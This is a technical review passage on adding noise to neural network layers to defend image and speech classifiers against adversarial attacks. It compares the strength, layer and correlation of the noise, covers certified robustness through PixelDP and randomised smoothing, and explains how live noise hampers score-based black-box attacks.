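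## Studies that vary the strength, layer and shape of the noise

The networks compared so far differ in architecture, loss and attack as well as in noise, so it is hard to tell from their results which noise works best. A few studies vary only the noise. In the most systematic of these, Preble and colleagues varied the noise's strength, its layer and its correlations between units.

### One noisy layer in a small network

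They used a LeNet-style network with three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, and tanh after every layer except the last. After ten epochs of ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, they built a noisy version in four steps:

1. Pass the training images through the network in clean and in attacked form, and record how the activations at one chosen layer differ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these differences. Its diagonal gives the variance of each unit, and the other entries show which units move together.
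3. Rescale the matrix to a chosen strength and add Gaussian noise with that covariance to the layer's activations.
4. Freeze all weights up to and including the noisy layer, and retrain the later layers for ten epochs on clean images.

The noise came in three shapes. Full noise uses the whole covariance matrix, so units that shift together under attack also receive correlated noise. Diagonal noise keeps each unit's variance but is independent across units. Identity noise is also independent but has the same variance for every unit, like the plain activation noise in most other studies. Estimating the matrix for the first two shapes normally requires attacked images, although the network never trains on them.

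To compare the shapes at equal strength, Preble and colleagues fixed the normalised trace of the covariance matrix C:

(1/n)·(C₁₁ + C₂₂ + … + C_nn)

This is the average variance per unit in a layer of n units. Their usual value against attacks was 2.0, which gives a σ of about 1.41. That σ is larger than any output of a tanh unit and far above the threshold Dziedzic and Krishnan proposed, which is roughly the standard deviation of the activations. The later layers can still work because they combine many units. If 100 units carry the same signal, averaging them reduces the σ of independent noise from 1.41 to 0.14.

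Freezing the early layers also stops the network from enlarging its activations, the usual way to reduce the effect of added noise, so the ratio of noise to signal stays the same throughout retraining. Goodfellow and colleagues had made such rescaling ineffective by rotating the hidden activations instead of adding noise to them. A rotation moves a long vector further than a short one, so enlarging the activations does not reduce its relative effect.

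Freezing the early layers also fixes A, the sensitivity of the noisy layer to the image, so training with noise can neither increase nor reduce how much they amplify an attack. Any robustness that comes from the weights must therefore come from the later layers.

### Independent and correlated noise

The table gives accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.16, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, with noise of variance 2.0 at the second convolutional layer. AutoPGD is the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

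| Attack | No noise | Identity noise | Diagonal noise | Full noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 0.00 | 0.04 (0.03–0.05) | 0.08 (0.06–0.09) | 0.33 (0.32–0.35) |
| PGD | 0.00 | 0.09 (0.07–0.11) | 0.13 (0.12–0.15) | 0.35 (0.35–0.36) |
| One gradient step | 0.16 (0.15–0.17) | 0.35 (0.33–0.37) | 0.39 (0.37–0.41) | 0.50 (0.49–0.51) |
| Square | 0.06 (0.05–0.07) | 0.59 (0.56–0.63) | 0.71 (0.68–0.73) | 0.75 (0.74–0.76) |

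Each figure is an average over ten runs with new initial weights and new noise. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out luck in training as the cause of the differences, but they don't account for the possibility that a better attack would lower accuracy further. The paper's text gives much higher accuracies for AutoPGD at a budget of 0.166, including 0.55 for full noise. These are close to its figures for a budget of 0.10, so 0.166 is probably a misprint.

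Plain independent noise gave almost no protection against AutoPGD at this budget, while correlated noise of the same average variance kept a third of the images correct. The hidden penalty offers an explanation. For noise with covariance C, the second-order term in the average loss becomes

½·tr(∇²L·C)

which reduces to the earlier formula when C = σ²I. Now suppose that C comes from small random changes to the pixels, with variance s² per pixel. A pixel change δ moves the noisy layer by about A·δ, so C is about s²·A·Aᵀ. With squared loss, and leaving out the term that depends on the network's errors, the penalty is then

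(s²/2)·‖J_k·A‖² = (s²/2)·‖J_0‖²

where J_k is the sensitivity of the logits to the noisy layer and J_0 their sensitivity to the image. Independent noise penalises J_k in all directions equally, including many that no change to the image can reach. Correlated noise concentrates the penalty on the directions that matter to an attacker. The argument is only a guide here, because A differs from image to image and noise with σ = 1.41 is not small.

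One comparison by Preble and colleagues tests this idea fairly directly. They estimated the covariance from images with Gaussian pixel noise instead of attacked images, so the whole method required no adversarial examples. Under AutoPGD at a budget of 0.04, the result was 0.69, compared with 0.72 when the covariance was estimated from AutoPGD itself. At a budget of 0.18, the covariance from pixel noise did better, with 0.33 compared with 0.25. Correlated noise can therefore keep its advantage without any knowledge of the attack.

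By the same argument, this version is close to Gaussian augmentation applied at a hidden layer. Ordinary Gaussian augmentation generally protected the network better than hidden-layer noise at small and medium attack budgets, and full noise at the second layer did better only at large budgets. Combining full noise with pixel noise of σ = 0.25 worked better than either method alone, particularly at large budgets.

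The direction of the noise mattered even more for ordinary image damage. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 0.64 with full noise of variance 0.5 estimated from blurred images, 0.29 with identity noise of the same variance, and 0.30 with no noise. A covariance estimated from one kind of damage rarely helped against another, but covariances from the three gradient-based attacks were almost interchangeable.

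Adversarial training, with 80% adversarial examples in the training data, still scored higher against PGD at a budget of 0.1 (0.74, compared with 0.57 for full noise). The comparison somewhat favours adversarial training, because it allowed every weight to change, while only the later layers of the noisy network could change.

### Was the noise on during the attacks?

Preble and colleagues do not say whether the noise stayed on at test time, and they do not mention any attack that averages over noise draws. The main open question about their results is therefore whether training with noise made the network more robust or noise at test time only made the attacks less effective.

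Some details suggest that the noise was on during evaluation. In their comparison with Gaussian augmentation, the pixel noise was active during both training and evaluation, and they describe the ten runs as capturing variability between trials as well as between networks. But they attribute the benefit to retraining moving the decision boundary and widening the margin, which would help just as much with the noise off.

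The Square attack provides another clue about whether the noise was live. It is a random search that keeps a change only if the network's scores indicate that it helped. On the network without noise, Square was nearly as damaging as AutoPGD, leaving accuracy at 0.06 instead of 0.00. On the noisy networks it was far less damaging than AutoPGD, with accuracy gaps of 42 percentage points for full noise, 63 for diagonal noise and 55 for identity noise. In the networks with independent noise, AutoPGD found adversarial examples for at least nine in ten images, but Square usually failed to find them. Live noise would produce this pattern, because a random score can make a harmful change look useless. However, flatter scores in a deterministic network might also slow down a random search, so the pattern is not conclusive.

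If the noise was on during the attacks, AutoPGD and PGD probably followed a single noisy gradient at each step, and averaging gradients over several noise draws could lower the white-box figures. Averaging might also change the ranking of the shapes, since full noise is largest in the directions that the attacker needs to explore. If the noise was off, the same figures would be some of the best evidence for training-only noise. Repeating the attacks with the noise off throughout would show which interpretation is right.

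### How strong the noise should be

The best noise strength depended on the attack or image corruption. Against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10, raising the variance of full noise from 0.5 to 2.0, which doubles σ, increased accuracy from 0.45 to 0.55. The best variance against this attack could be higher, since 2.0 was the largest tested. Weaker noise was often better against the Square attack and most image corruptions. Under medium motion blur, for example, accuracy was 0.70 at a variance of 0.5 and 0.64 at 2.0. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, regardless of which images were used to compute the covariance.

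Preble and colleagues found a clearer optimum in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model to more than 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and added noise after its first block, with average variances of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Under PGD, the best variance was 1 at a budget of 4/255 and 4 at 8/255. These variances correspond to σ = 1 and σ = 2, so the best noise level doubled when the budget doubled. The tested variances were widely spaced, but the pattern makes sense if noise has to be about as large as the disturbance the attack causes at that layer.

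At these best settings, full noise brought a statistically significant gain under attack, and clean accuracy again fell as the noise increased. With only four runs per setting, the two-sided rank test reaches the 5% level only if every run in one group beats every run in the other, so the gain was at least consistent. The same doubt about noise at test time applies to the transformer experiment. Its noise variance of 4 cannot be compared with the tanh network's 2.0, because the transformer's activations are not bounded in the same way.

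### Which layer should receive it

In the tanh network, noise in a convolutional layer always worked better than noise in a fully connected one. The first two layers were best against AutoPGD. At a budget of 0.10 and a variance of 2.0, the accuracies were:

| Noisy layer | Identity noise | Diagonal noise | Full noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Second convolution | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

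Layer choice mattered most for plain noise, with accuracy almost doubling when the noise moved from the second layer to the first. At the first layer, correlations helped only at the largest budget, 0.2. Preble and colleagues suggest that attacks there may act on individual units instead of groups, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that a single convolution leaves the activations close to the pixels, so independent noise there behaves much like pixel noise.

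These results fit the prediction that early noise should protect more of the network. But the design exaggerates the difference between layers, because it retrained only the layers after the noise. Five layers could adapt when the noise was at the first layer, but only the last layer could when it was at the fifth. Retraining the same layers in every case would show how much of the advantage of early noise comes from its position.

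Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, found a similar order without freezing any layers. They trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with added perturbations computed from the gradient at each hidden layer. When they perturbed one layer at a time, robustness fell steadily with depth. Perturbing the first four layers together gave the best result, and including deeper layers reduced robustness. They conclude that deep layers matter less, not that perturbing them is harmful in itself. This comparison used only FGSM, and gradient-based perturbations are much more damaging than random ones of the same size, so it supports the order of the layers but not the size of the effect.

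### An attack designed for the hidden layers

Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki compared noise at the input with noise in the hidden layers, using their own attack. According to the University of Tokyo's *Brain inspires more robust AI* (2023), they designed it to overcome the usual defence of adding noise to the input. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which lie close to the original image, theirs lie far from it in pixel space but close to it in the activations of a hidden layer, and the network still misclassifies them.

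According to a Japanese account by the neurointelligence institute IRCN (2023), Ukita and Ohki generated adversarial images for several datasets, then added noise to either the input or the hidden layers. Far more images returned to the correct class when the noise was in the hidden layers.

The attack's design makes this result likely. Noise can undo an attack when it is about as large as the distance the attack has moved the image. Here that distance was large at the input and small in the hidden layer, so only noise in the hidden layer had a good chance of reversing it. The adversarial images were also made before the noise was added. An attacker who knew about the noise could have pushed the hidden activations further past the boundary, as adaptive attackers did against the pixel noise that Dziedzic and Krishnan tested.

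The experiment shows that noise at one layer protects mainly against changes that are small at that layer. The university's announcement acknowledges that the defence currently "only works on this specific kind of attack", and Ukita expects future attackers to look for ways around the noise. Random Self-Ensemble had already used random noise in a network's inner layers to improve resilience in 2017, although the announcement presents this defence as the first to do so.

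### Networks modelled on the visual cortex

Real neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques and colleagues, 2020) introduced VOneNets, which imitate this variability. A VOneNet replaces the first layers of an image classifier with a fixed model of V1, the first visual area of the primate cortex. The model applies filters that respond to stripes of particular widths and orientations, followed by simple nonlinear functions and noise. Only the layers after the noise are trainable, so, as in the frozen tanh network, training cannot make the noise relatively smaller by enlarging the signal.

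The noise is Poisson-like, which means that its variance grows with the activation. In the standard settings, a unit with activation z receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation

√(0.35·z + 0.07) / 0.35

or about 0.76 when z = 0 and 1.85 when z = 1. The survey *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that, in the original experiments, noise used only in training improved adversarial robustness more than noise used only at test time. At least part of the benefit must then lie in the trained weights.

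*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) examined what the noise does inside such networks. It compared an ordinary ResNet-50, an adversarially trained one, and VOneNets with either Poisson-like or Gaussian noise. The Gaussian noise had the same standard deviation in every unit, matched to the average activation. The two VOneNets had similar accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so the exact distribution of the noise seems to matter little when its strength is comparable.

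They then compared two clouds of activations. One contained the responses to repeated presentations of a clean image, which differ only because of the noise. The other contained the responses to many attacked versions of the same image. They used a linear classifier to tell the two clouds apart and measured the overlap as its error rate divided by the 50% expected from guessing.

Suppose an attack shifts the activations by a distance δ, and independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to both the clean and the attacked activations. The best possible classifier for telling the two apart errs with probability Φ(−δ/(2σ)), so the overlap is 2Φ(−δ/(2σ)). The overlap is 80% when δ is half of σ and 5% when δ is four times σ. At 80% overlap, the output distributions for the two images must be similar, whatever the weights of the layers after the noise, and an attack can lower the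 probability of a correct answer by at most 20 percentage points.

Dapello and colleagues found that, in networks trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and speech, small attacks produced clouds of activations that overlapped with those from clean inputs. The overlap shrank as the attacks grew. Unlike many robustness gains from randomised networks, this protection does not depend on disrupting the attacker's gradient estimates. It works only while the noise is on, and only against attacks that are small compared with the noise at a given layer.

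More noise masks larger attacks, but it also makes the activations of different classes overlap. In a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise levels up to σ = 10, clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, while accuracy under attack rose and then fell. The average activation was only 0.42 before noise was added, so most of these noise levels were far larger than the signal. With Poisson-like noise, accuracy under attack rose and then levelled off, perhaps because the least active units received the least noise.

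### Switching the noise off in a speech network

The same study directly tests training-only noise in a network that recognises which of 793 words someone says in a two-second recording. A fixed model of the inner ear turns the sound into a picture of its frequencies over time, and a ResNet-50 classifies that picture. Dapello and colleagues added Gaussian noise between the two stages and trained separate networks with σ from 0 to 0.5. Robustness was highest at σ = 0.125, where the noise was about as large as the average signal.

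They attacked the networks with PGD, changing each value of the sound wave by at most 0.001. When the noise was on, they averaged the gradient over eight draws of the noise at each step, and more draws did not make the attack stronger. With the noise on, the network was only slightly less accurate under attack than an adversarially trained one. With the noise off during both the attack and the test, its accuracy was lower, but still significantly higher than that of a network trained without noise.

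This second result is strong evidence that noise can improve the weights, since the network was deterministic during the attack and the attack used exact gradients. The reported accuracy is also the lowest found across different step sizes and numbers of steps. However, the evaluation did not include an attack with a different loss or a gradient-free attack, and it used small sets of recordings. The noise also entered before the first trainable layer, so it was input noise for the trained part of the network, and its penalty reached every trainable weight. The penalty from noise added deeper in the network would not reach all of them.

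With the noise on, the clouds of activations from attacked recordings were also much harder to separate in the late layers, as in the VOneNets. With it off, they were about as easy to separate as in the adversarially trained network. Training with noise therefore seems to change the weights in a way that still protects the network when the noise is off, while live noise adds a second form of protection by making clean and attacked activations overlap.

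Noise may protect a network more when it follows a fixed early stage. Dapello and colleagues note that in the original VOneNet experiments, adding noise after an ordinary trained convolution protected the network less than adding it after the fixed V1 filters. Training can scale up a convolution's outputs, which reduces the relative effect of the noise, though the V1 filters may also help in some other way.

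### VOneNets at the standard budget

The geometric study mostly attacked its ImageNet networks with budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, retested the idea on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they describe as 16 times the budget in the original VOneNet experiments. They replaced the first layer of a small three-layer convolutional network with the V1 model. They also tried wavelet scattering, a fixed transform that describes the patterns in an image at several scales. Their PGD attack took 20 steps and averaged ten gradients at each step, and they also ran the version of AutoAttack designed for randomized networks.

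| First stage and noise | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 model, no noise | 64.42% | 0.93% | 0.00% |
| V1 model, Gaussian, σ = 0.35 | 63.01% | 0.01% | 7.22% |
| V1 model, Poisson-like | 58.66% | 9.47% | 27.57% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.44% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Wavelets, Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 56.27% | 20.74% | 39.75% |
| Wavelets, Gaussian, σ = 0.2 | 46.12% | 24.84% | 39.88% |
| Wavelets, Gaussian, σ = 0.35 | 36.02% | 22.98% | 33.52% |
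| Ordinary first layer, adversarial training | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

At this budget, the VOneNet's accuracy under PGD was below the 10% expected from guessing. Neither kind of first stage had any robustness without noise.

Su and Kempe conclude that the V1 model needs its elaborate Poisson-like noise, because uniform Gaussian noise gave no robustness under PGD. But their Gaussian noise was much weaker, with a largest standard deviation of 0.35, less than half of what the Poisson-like formula gives even to a silent unit. Noise at σ = 0.35 was evidently mild for the V1 network, since it lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, compared with 40 in the wavelet network. Together with the similar results of the two matched VOneNets on ImageNet, this suggests that the difference in robustness came from the strength of the noise relative to the signal, not from its distribution.

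Under PGD, the best wavelet network reached 24.84% accuracy, compared with 31.49% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 12 percentage points lower. The wavelet networks look more robust than the adversarially trained one under AutoAttack, but every random network in the table scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, the same anomaly as in Wu and Han's results. The PGD figures are therefore better upper limits on the random networks' robustness.

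## Guarantees, noise level and clean accuracy

Attacks can only set an upper limit on robust accuracy, but noise that stays on at test time also makes a lower limit possible. If a network averages its predictions over many noise draws, one can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the averaged prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the averaged network classifies correctly and for which the proof covers a stated radius. It is a lower limit on the network's accuracy against any attack within that radius.

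### The differential-privacy argument

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee of this kind for large image networks. Its method, PixelDP, adapts differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any one person's record. The publisher adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any published result. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

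Let A be a network with a noisy layer, and let x and x′ be two images at most L apart in L2 distance. The network is private for changes of size L if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(x) in S) ≤ e^β · P(A(x′) in S) + γ

Small values of β and γ mean that the two images produce nearly the same distribution of outputs. (Privacy researchers write ε and δ for these two numbers, but ε here already stands for the perturbation budget.) The proof has four steps:

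1. Suppose the layers before the noise can stretch a change by a factor of at most K, their Lipschitz constant. An image change of length L then moves the activations by at most K·L. Gaussian noise with σ = K·L·√(2 ln(1.25/γ))/β is large enough to make the noisy activations private, provided that β is at most 1.
2. The later layers receive only the noisy activations. No calculation on private data can undo the privacy, so the class scores are private too.
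3. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the same inequality holds for their averages over the noise.
4. An attacker can therefore push the top class's average score from p_A down to (p_A − γ)/e^β at worst, and lift a rival's from p_B up to e^β·p_B + γ at most. If the lowered score still exceeds the raised one, no change of length L alters the prediction.

Lecuyer and colleagues used β = 1 and γ = 0.05, which gives σ ≈ 2.54·L when K = 1. If the average scores are 0.95 for the top class and 0.05 for its rival, the top score stays at or above 0.33 and the rival score at or below 0.19, so the prediction is safe. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.10, the limits are 0.313 and 0.322, and the proof narrowly fails because the rival's upper limit exceeds the top class's lower limit.

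Nobody can calculate a deep network's average scores exactly, so PixelDP estimates them by sampling and allows for the sampling error. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability. Certifying a CIFAR-10 prediction typically took 300 noise draws and 0.42 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single draw. To predict a class without certifying it, 25 draws were enough.

### Controlling the layers before the noise

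The proof needs a value for K. For a linear layer, including a convolution, K is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and a ReLU after it does not increase K. For several layers in a row, the product of their individual values is an upper bound on K. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, although the true K may be much smaller. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early, and put it after the first convolution. The proof also requires that no connection carry the clean signal past the noisy layer, because step 2 would then fail.

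The ImageNet model instead has its noise layer in a small autoencoder, after the first convolution. The autoencoder was trained and placed in front of an existing Inception-v3 classifier, which was then fine-tuned for 20,000 steps. The noise layer thus protects a large network without changing that network's structure.

Training also has to keep K fixed. Lecuyer and colleagues warn that ordinary training would increase K and void the guarantee, so after each update they adjust the weights in the layers before the noise to keep K at or below 1. Most experiments with activation noise impose no such limit, so the network can weaken the noise's effect by scaling up its activations.

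### A larger radius from the same noise

PixelDP's bound is valid but pessimistic. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one for Gaussian noise. In randomised smoothing, a base network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the smoothed network returns the most frequent answer. If the top class wins with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, that answer cannot change within an L2 radius of

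R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The proof is based on the worst base network that fits the observed probabilities. Suppose the attacker shifts the image by a distance r. Among all networks that give class A to a share p_A of the noisy copies before the shift, the one that gives it least often afterwards has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests. For that network, the probability of class A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), while the runner-up's rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). These two values are equal at r = R, and for any other boundary the top class does at least as well.

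The flat boundary, used earlier as an approximation, is thus the worst case here. The proof holds for any base network, including a random one, so the guarantee still holds when noise is also added in deeper layers. Random Self-Ensemble, for example, adds noise of σ = 0.2 to both the pixels and its inner layers. If it decided by majority vote, an input for which one class won 90% of the draws and the runner-up won 10% would have a certified radius of 0.26.

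Noise at a hidden layer needs one more step. Applied to the layers after the noise, the formula gives a radius R measured in activations. The layers before the noise turn an image change of length r into an activation change of at most K·r, so the radius in the image is

R_image = R/K

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. If the early layers can double a change (K = 2), the radius in the image is 0.32. With the best choice of β and γ, PixelDP's bound gives only about 0.20 for K = 1 and 0.10 for K = 2.

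Enlarging the activations cannot strengthen this certificate. If a network multiplies its early outputs by ten, the noise affects it less and p_A rises, but K also grows tenfold. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) confirms that rescaling the early layers does not tighten the bound. Its early layers preserve lengths, so K = 1 and the radius is the same in the image as at the hidden layer. The advantage of hidden noise in this design is speed, because the early layers run once per image and only the later ones run again for every noise draw. Certified accuracy was slightly lower than with pixel noise.

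### What more noise costs

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five datasets. They set the noise for a chosen attack size L, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the clean accuracy for each L, with the approximate σ for K = 1.

| Noise set for | Approximate σ | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
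| L = 0.03 | 0.08 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
| L = 0.1 | 0.25 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| L = 0.3 | 0.76 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| L = 1.0 | 2.5 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

The certified radii were small:

| Dataset | Noise set for | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L = 0.3 | 0.19 | 91.6% |
| MNIST | L = 0.3 | 0.39 | 65% |
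| SVHN | L = 0.1 | 0.10 | about 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | L = 0.1 | 0.10 | about 60% |
| ImageNet | L = 0.1 | 0.09 | 59% |
| ImageNet | L = 0.3 | 0.20 | 40% |

Lecuyer and colleagues report the same pattern for CIFAR-100, with more noise lowering certified accuracy at small radii and raising it at large ones, but they give no figures for certified accuracy on this dataset.

Cohen and colleagues added noise to the pixels and trained each base network with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ. They used a 110-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The last four columns give certified accuracy at each L2 radius.

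| Dataset | σ | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 67% | – | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 57% | – | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 44% | – | 38% | 33% | 26% |

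The zeros come from the limited number of draws, which was 100,000 per image in Cohen and colleagues' work. Even if all the draws agree, they show with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25 the limit is 0.95, so no image can reach a radius of 1.0. More draws would raise the limit very slowly.

For fixed probabilities, doubling σ doubles the radius. In practice, more noise also makes the base network less accurate, which lowers p_A and offsets part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, increasing σ from 0.25 to 1.00 lowers clean accuracy by 30 percentage points and raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 from 0% to 14%. The best σ therefore depends on the size of the attack one wants to withstand. In PixelDP's CIFAR-10 tests, the network built for L = 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03, the one built for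 L = 0.1 had the highest from there to 0.14, and the one built for L = 0.3 had the highest beyond that.

As noise increases, clean accuracy falls sooner on harder datasets, at least while the noise is moderate. The fairest comparison is between SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which were tested with the same image size and architecture. At L = 0.1, clean accuracy fell by 3.2, 8.5 and 16.2 percentage points respectively. On MNIST, with a smaller network, it fell by 0.1 points.

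At L = 1.0 the order no longer holds. Accuracy on MNIST drops to the level of guessing, while ImageNet, with a thousand classes, keeps 37.7%. Image size probably explains much of this. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under noise that would make small ones unrecognisable. Averaging each block of four neighbouring pixels halves the noise, so a classifier for small images can handle images twice as wide and high at double the σ, with double the certified radius. An easy dataset of small images can therefore tolerate noise up to some level and then fail abruptly. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a milder drop on MNIST with ordinary randomised smoothing, from 97.4% clean accuracy at σ = 0.5 to 77.0% at σ = 1.0.

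All these radii are in the L2 norm, and they guarantee little against attacks at the usual L∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 1.74 is needed to cover every L∞ change of up to 8/255, and Cohen and colleagues certified at most 14% of images at a radius of 1.5. Measured accuracy also depends on the norm. Under L2 attacks, PixelDP's CIFAR-10 network was about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. Under L∞ attacks, its accuracy was eight percentage points lower at a budget of 0.01 and fell to zero at 0.06, where the adversarially trained network had 22%.

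The proofs also give conservative bounds. PixelDP's ImageNet network for L = 0.1 kept more than 60% accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack of L2 size 0.5, although its certified accuracy of 59% applied only to attacks up to size 0.09. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 noise draws. True robust accuracy at 0.5 lies between the certified and measured accuracy at that size, which is a wide range.

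### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods have far surpassed the figures from 2018 and 2019. They clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise, and then classify the result. The proof still applies because the cleaning step becomes part of the base network. The table compares one such ImageNet network with Cohen and colleagues' at σ = 0.5.

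| ImageNet network | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

The formula for the radius has changed little. *Position* (2025), a critique of how far certificates ensure security, still describes bounds like those of Cohen and colleagues as the best performing. The progress has come from base networks that classify noisy images more accurately, so the loss of clean accuracy is now smaller than in the older tables.

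Sampling still takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image, and lists as a further drawback that up to 0.1% of certificates may be false. Its own architecture instead limits how far each layer can stretch a change in its input, which gives a deterministic guarantee without noise.

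*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) avoids most of the sampling by calculating how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. It reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 in L1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). This figure is not comparable with the 43% in Cohen and colleagues' table, because the L1 norm of a change is never smaller than its L2 length and the result depends on the approximation.

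### Why training-only noise has no certificate

None of these guarantees covers a network that runs without noise, however much noise it had in training. Lecuyer and colleagues state that the validity of their certificates depends only on the noise at prediction time, so in principle one could train without noise.

Training with noise matters because it makes the certificates large enough to be useful. Without it, PixelDP's certified accuracy was close to zero, because the network could not classify inputs from noisy activations. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports results for the version of PixelDP's bound that uses Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 10.6% after ordinary training, about the level of guessing, and 55.7% after training with noise. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was lower when the noise level σ differed between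 training and prediction, and that training with less noise than was used for prediction seemed worse than training with more.

The proof fails without test-time noise because it relies on overlap between noisy versions of a clean image and noisy versions of its attacked copy, the same kind of overlap that protected the VOneNets. Without noise, each set of versions shrinks to a single image, and the proof doesn't limit how much the network's outputs for two different images can differ. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certified networks, expresses this as a limit on slope. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base network. This limit goes to infinity as σ goes to zero.

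A smoothed network can have a large certified radius at an image where a tiny change fools its base network. Let σ = 0.5, and suppose that the base network is right everywhere except in a thin slab of image space between 0.01 and 0.02 from a clean image. Noise moves the image into the slab on about 0.8% of draws. With p_A = 0.992 and p_B = 0.008, the smoothed network has a certified radius of 1.2. Without noise, a change of 0.015 towards the slab fools the base network. Training with noise also provides little signal for correcting the errors in the slab, since so few draws land there.

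A radius R calculated by testing a network with noise is therefore not guaranteed for the same network with the noise off. Cohen and colleagues prove an exception for linear classifiers with two classes, where smoothing never changes the answer, so the radius applies to both versions. The exception does not extend to deep networks, which are not linear.

Other methods can certify a deterministic network, for example by bounding its Lipschitz constant or by searching exhaustively for adversarial examples. These methods use only the finished weights, so the proof does not involve the training noise. The noise could still help by producing weights that are easier to certify. In 2019, however, Cohen and colleagues described Lipschitz bounds as very loose for expressive networks, and exhaustive searches had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

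## Black-box attacks

Noise that stays on at test time can make the outputs a black-box attacker receives unreliable, even if the decision boundary has not moved. If noise is used only during training, the attacker receives the network's exact output for every query, so any protection has to come from the weights.

### How noise hides a difference in scores

A score-based attacker makes a small trial change to the image and compares the scores before and after. The Square attack keeps the change if the correct class's lead has shrunk. Other attacks, such as NES, estimate the gradient from the effects of many random changes.

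Suppose the correct logit leads by 2.00 and a trial change would cut the lead to 1.98. If live noise gives each reading of the lead a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or 0.14. That is seven times the effect the attacker is looking for. Repeating each query K times and averaging the answers divides this error by √K:

| Repeats K | Queries per comparison | Error in the difference | Wrong comparisons |
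|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.141 | 44% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.045 | 33% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.014 | 8% |
| 200 | 400 | 0.010 | 2% |

With 10,000 queries, an attacker can make 5,000 comparisons at K = 1 but only 50 at K = 100, where K is the number of queries averaged per reading. Averaging matters most for an attack that stores its lowest reading instead of measuring again. If noise produced a single unusually low reading of 1.75, such an attack would reject nearly every useful change that followed, because more accurate readings are all higher.

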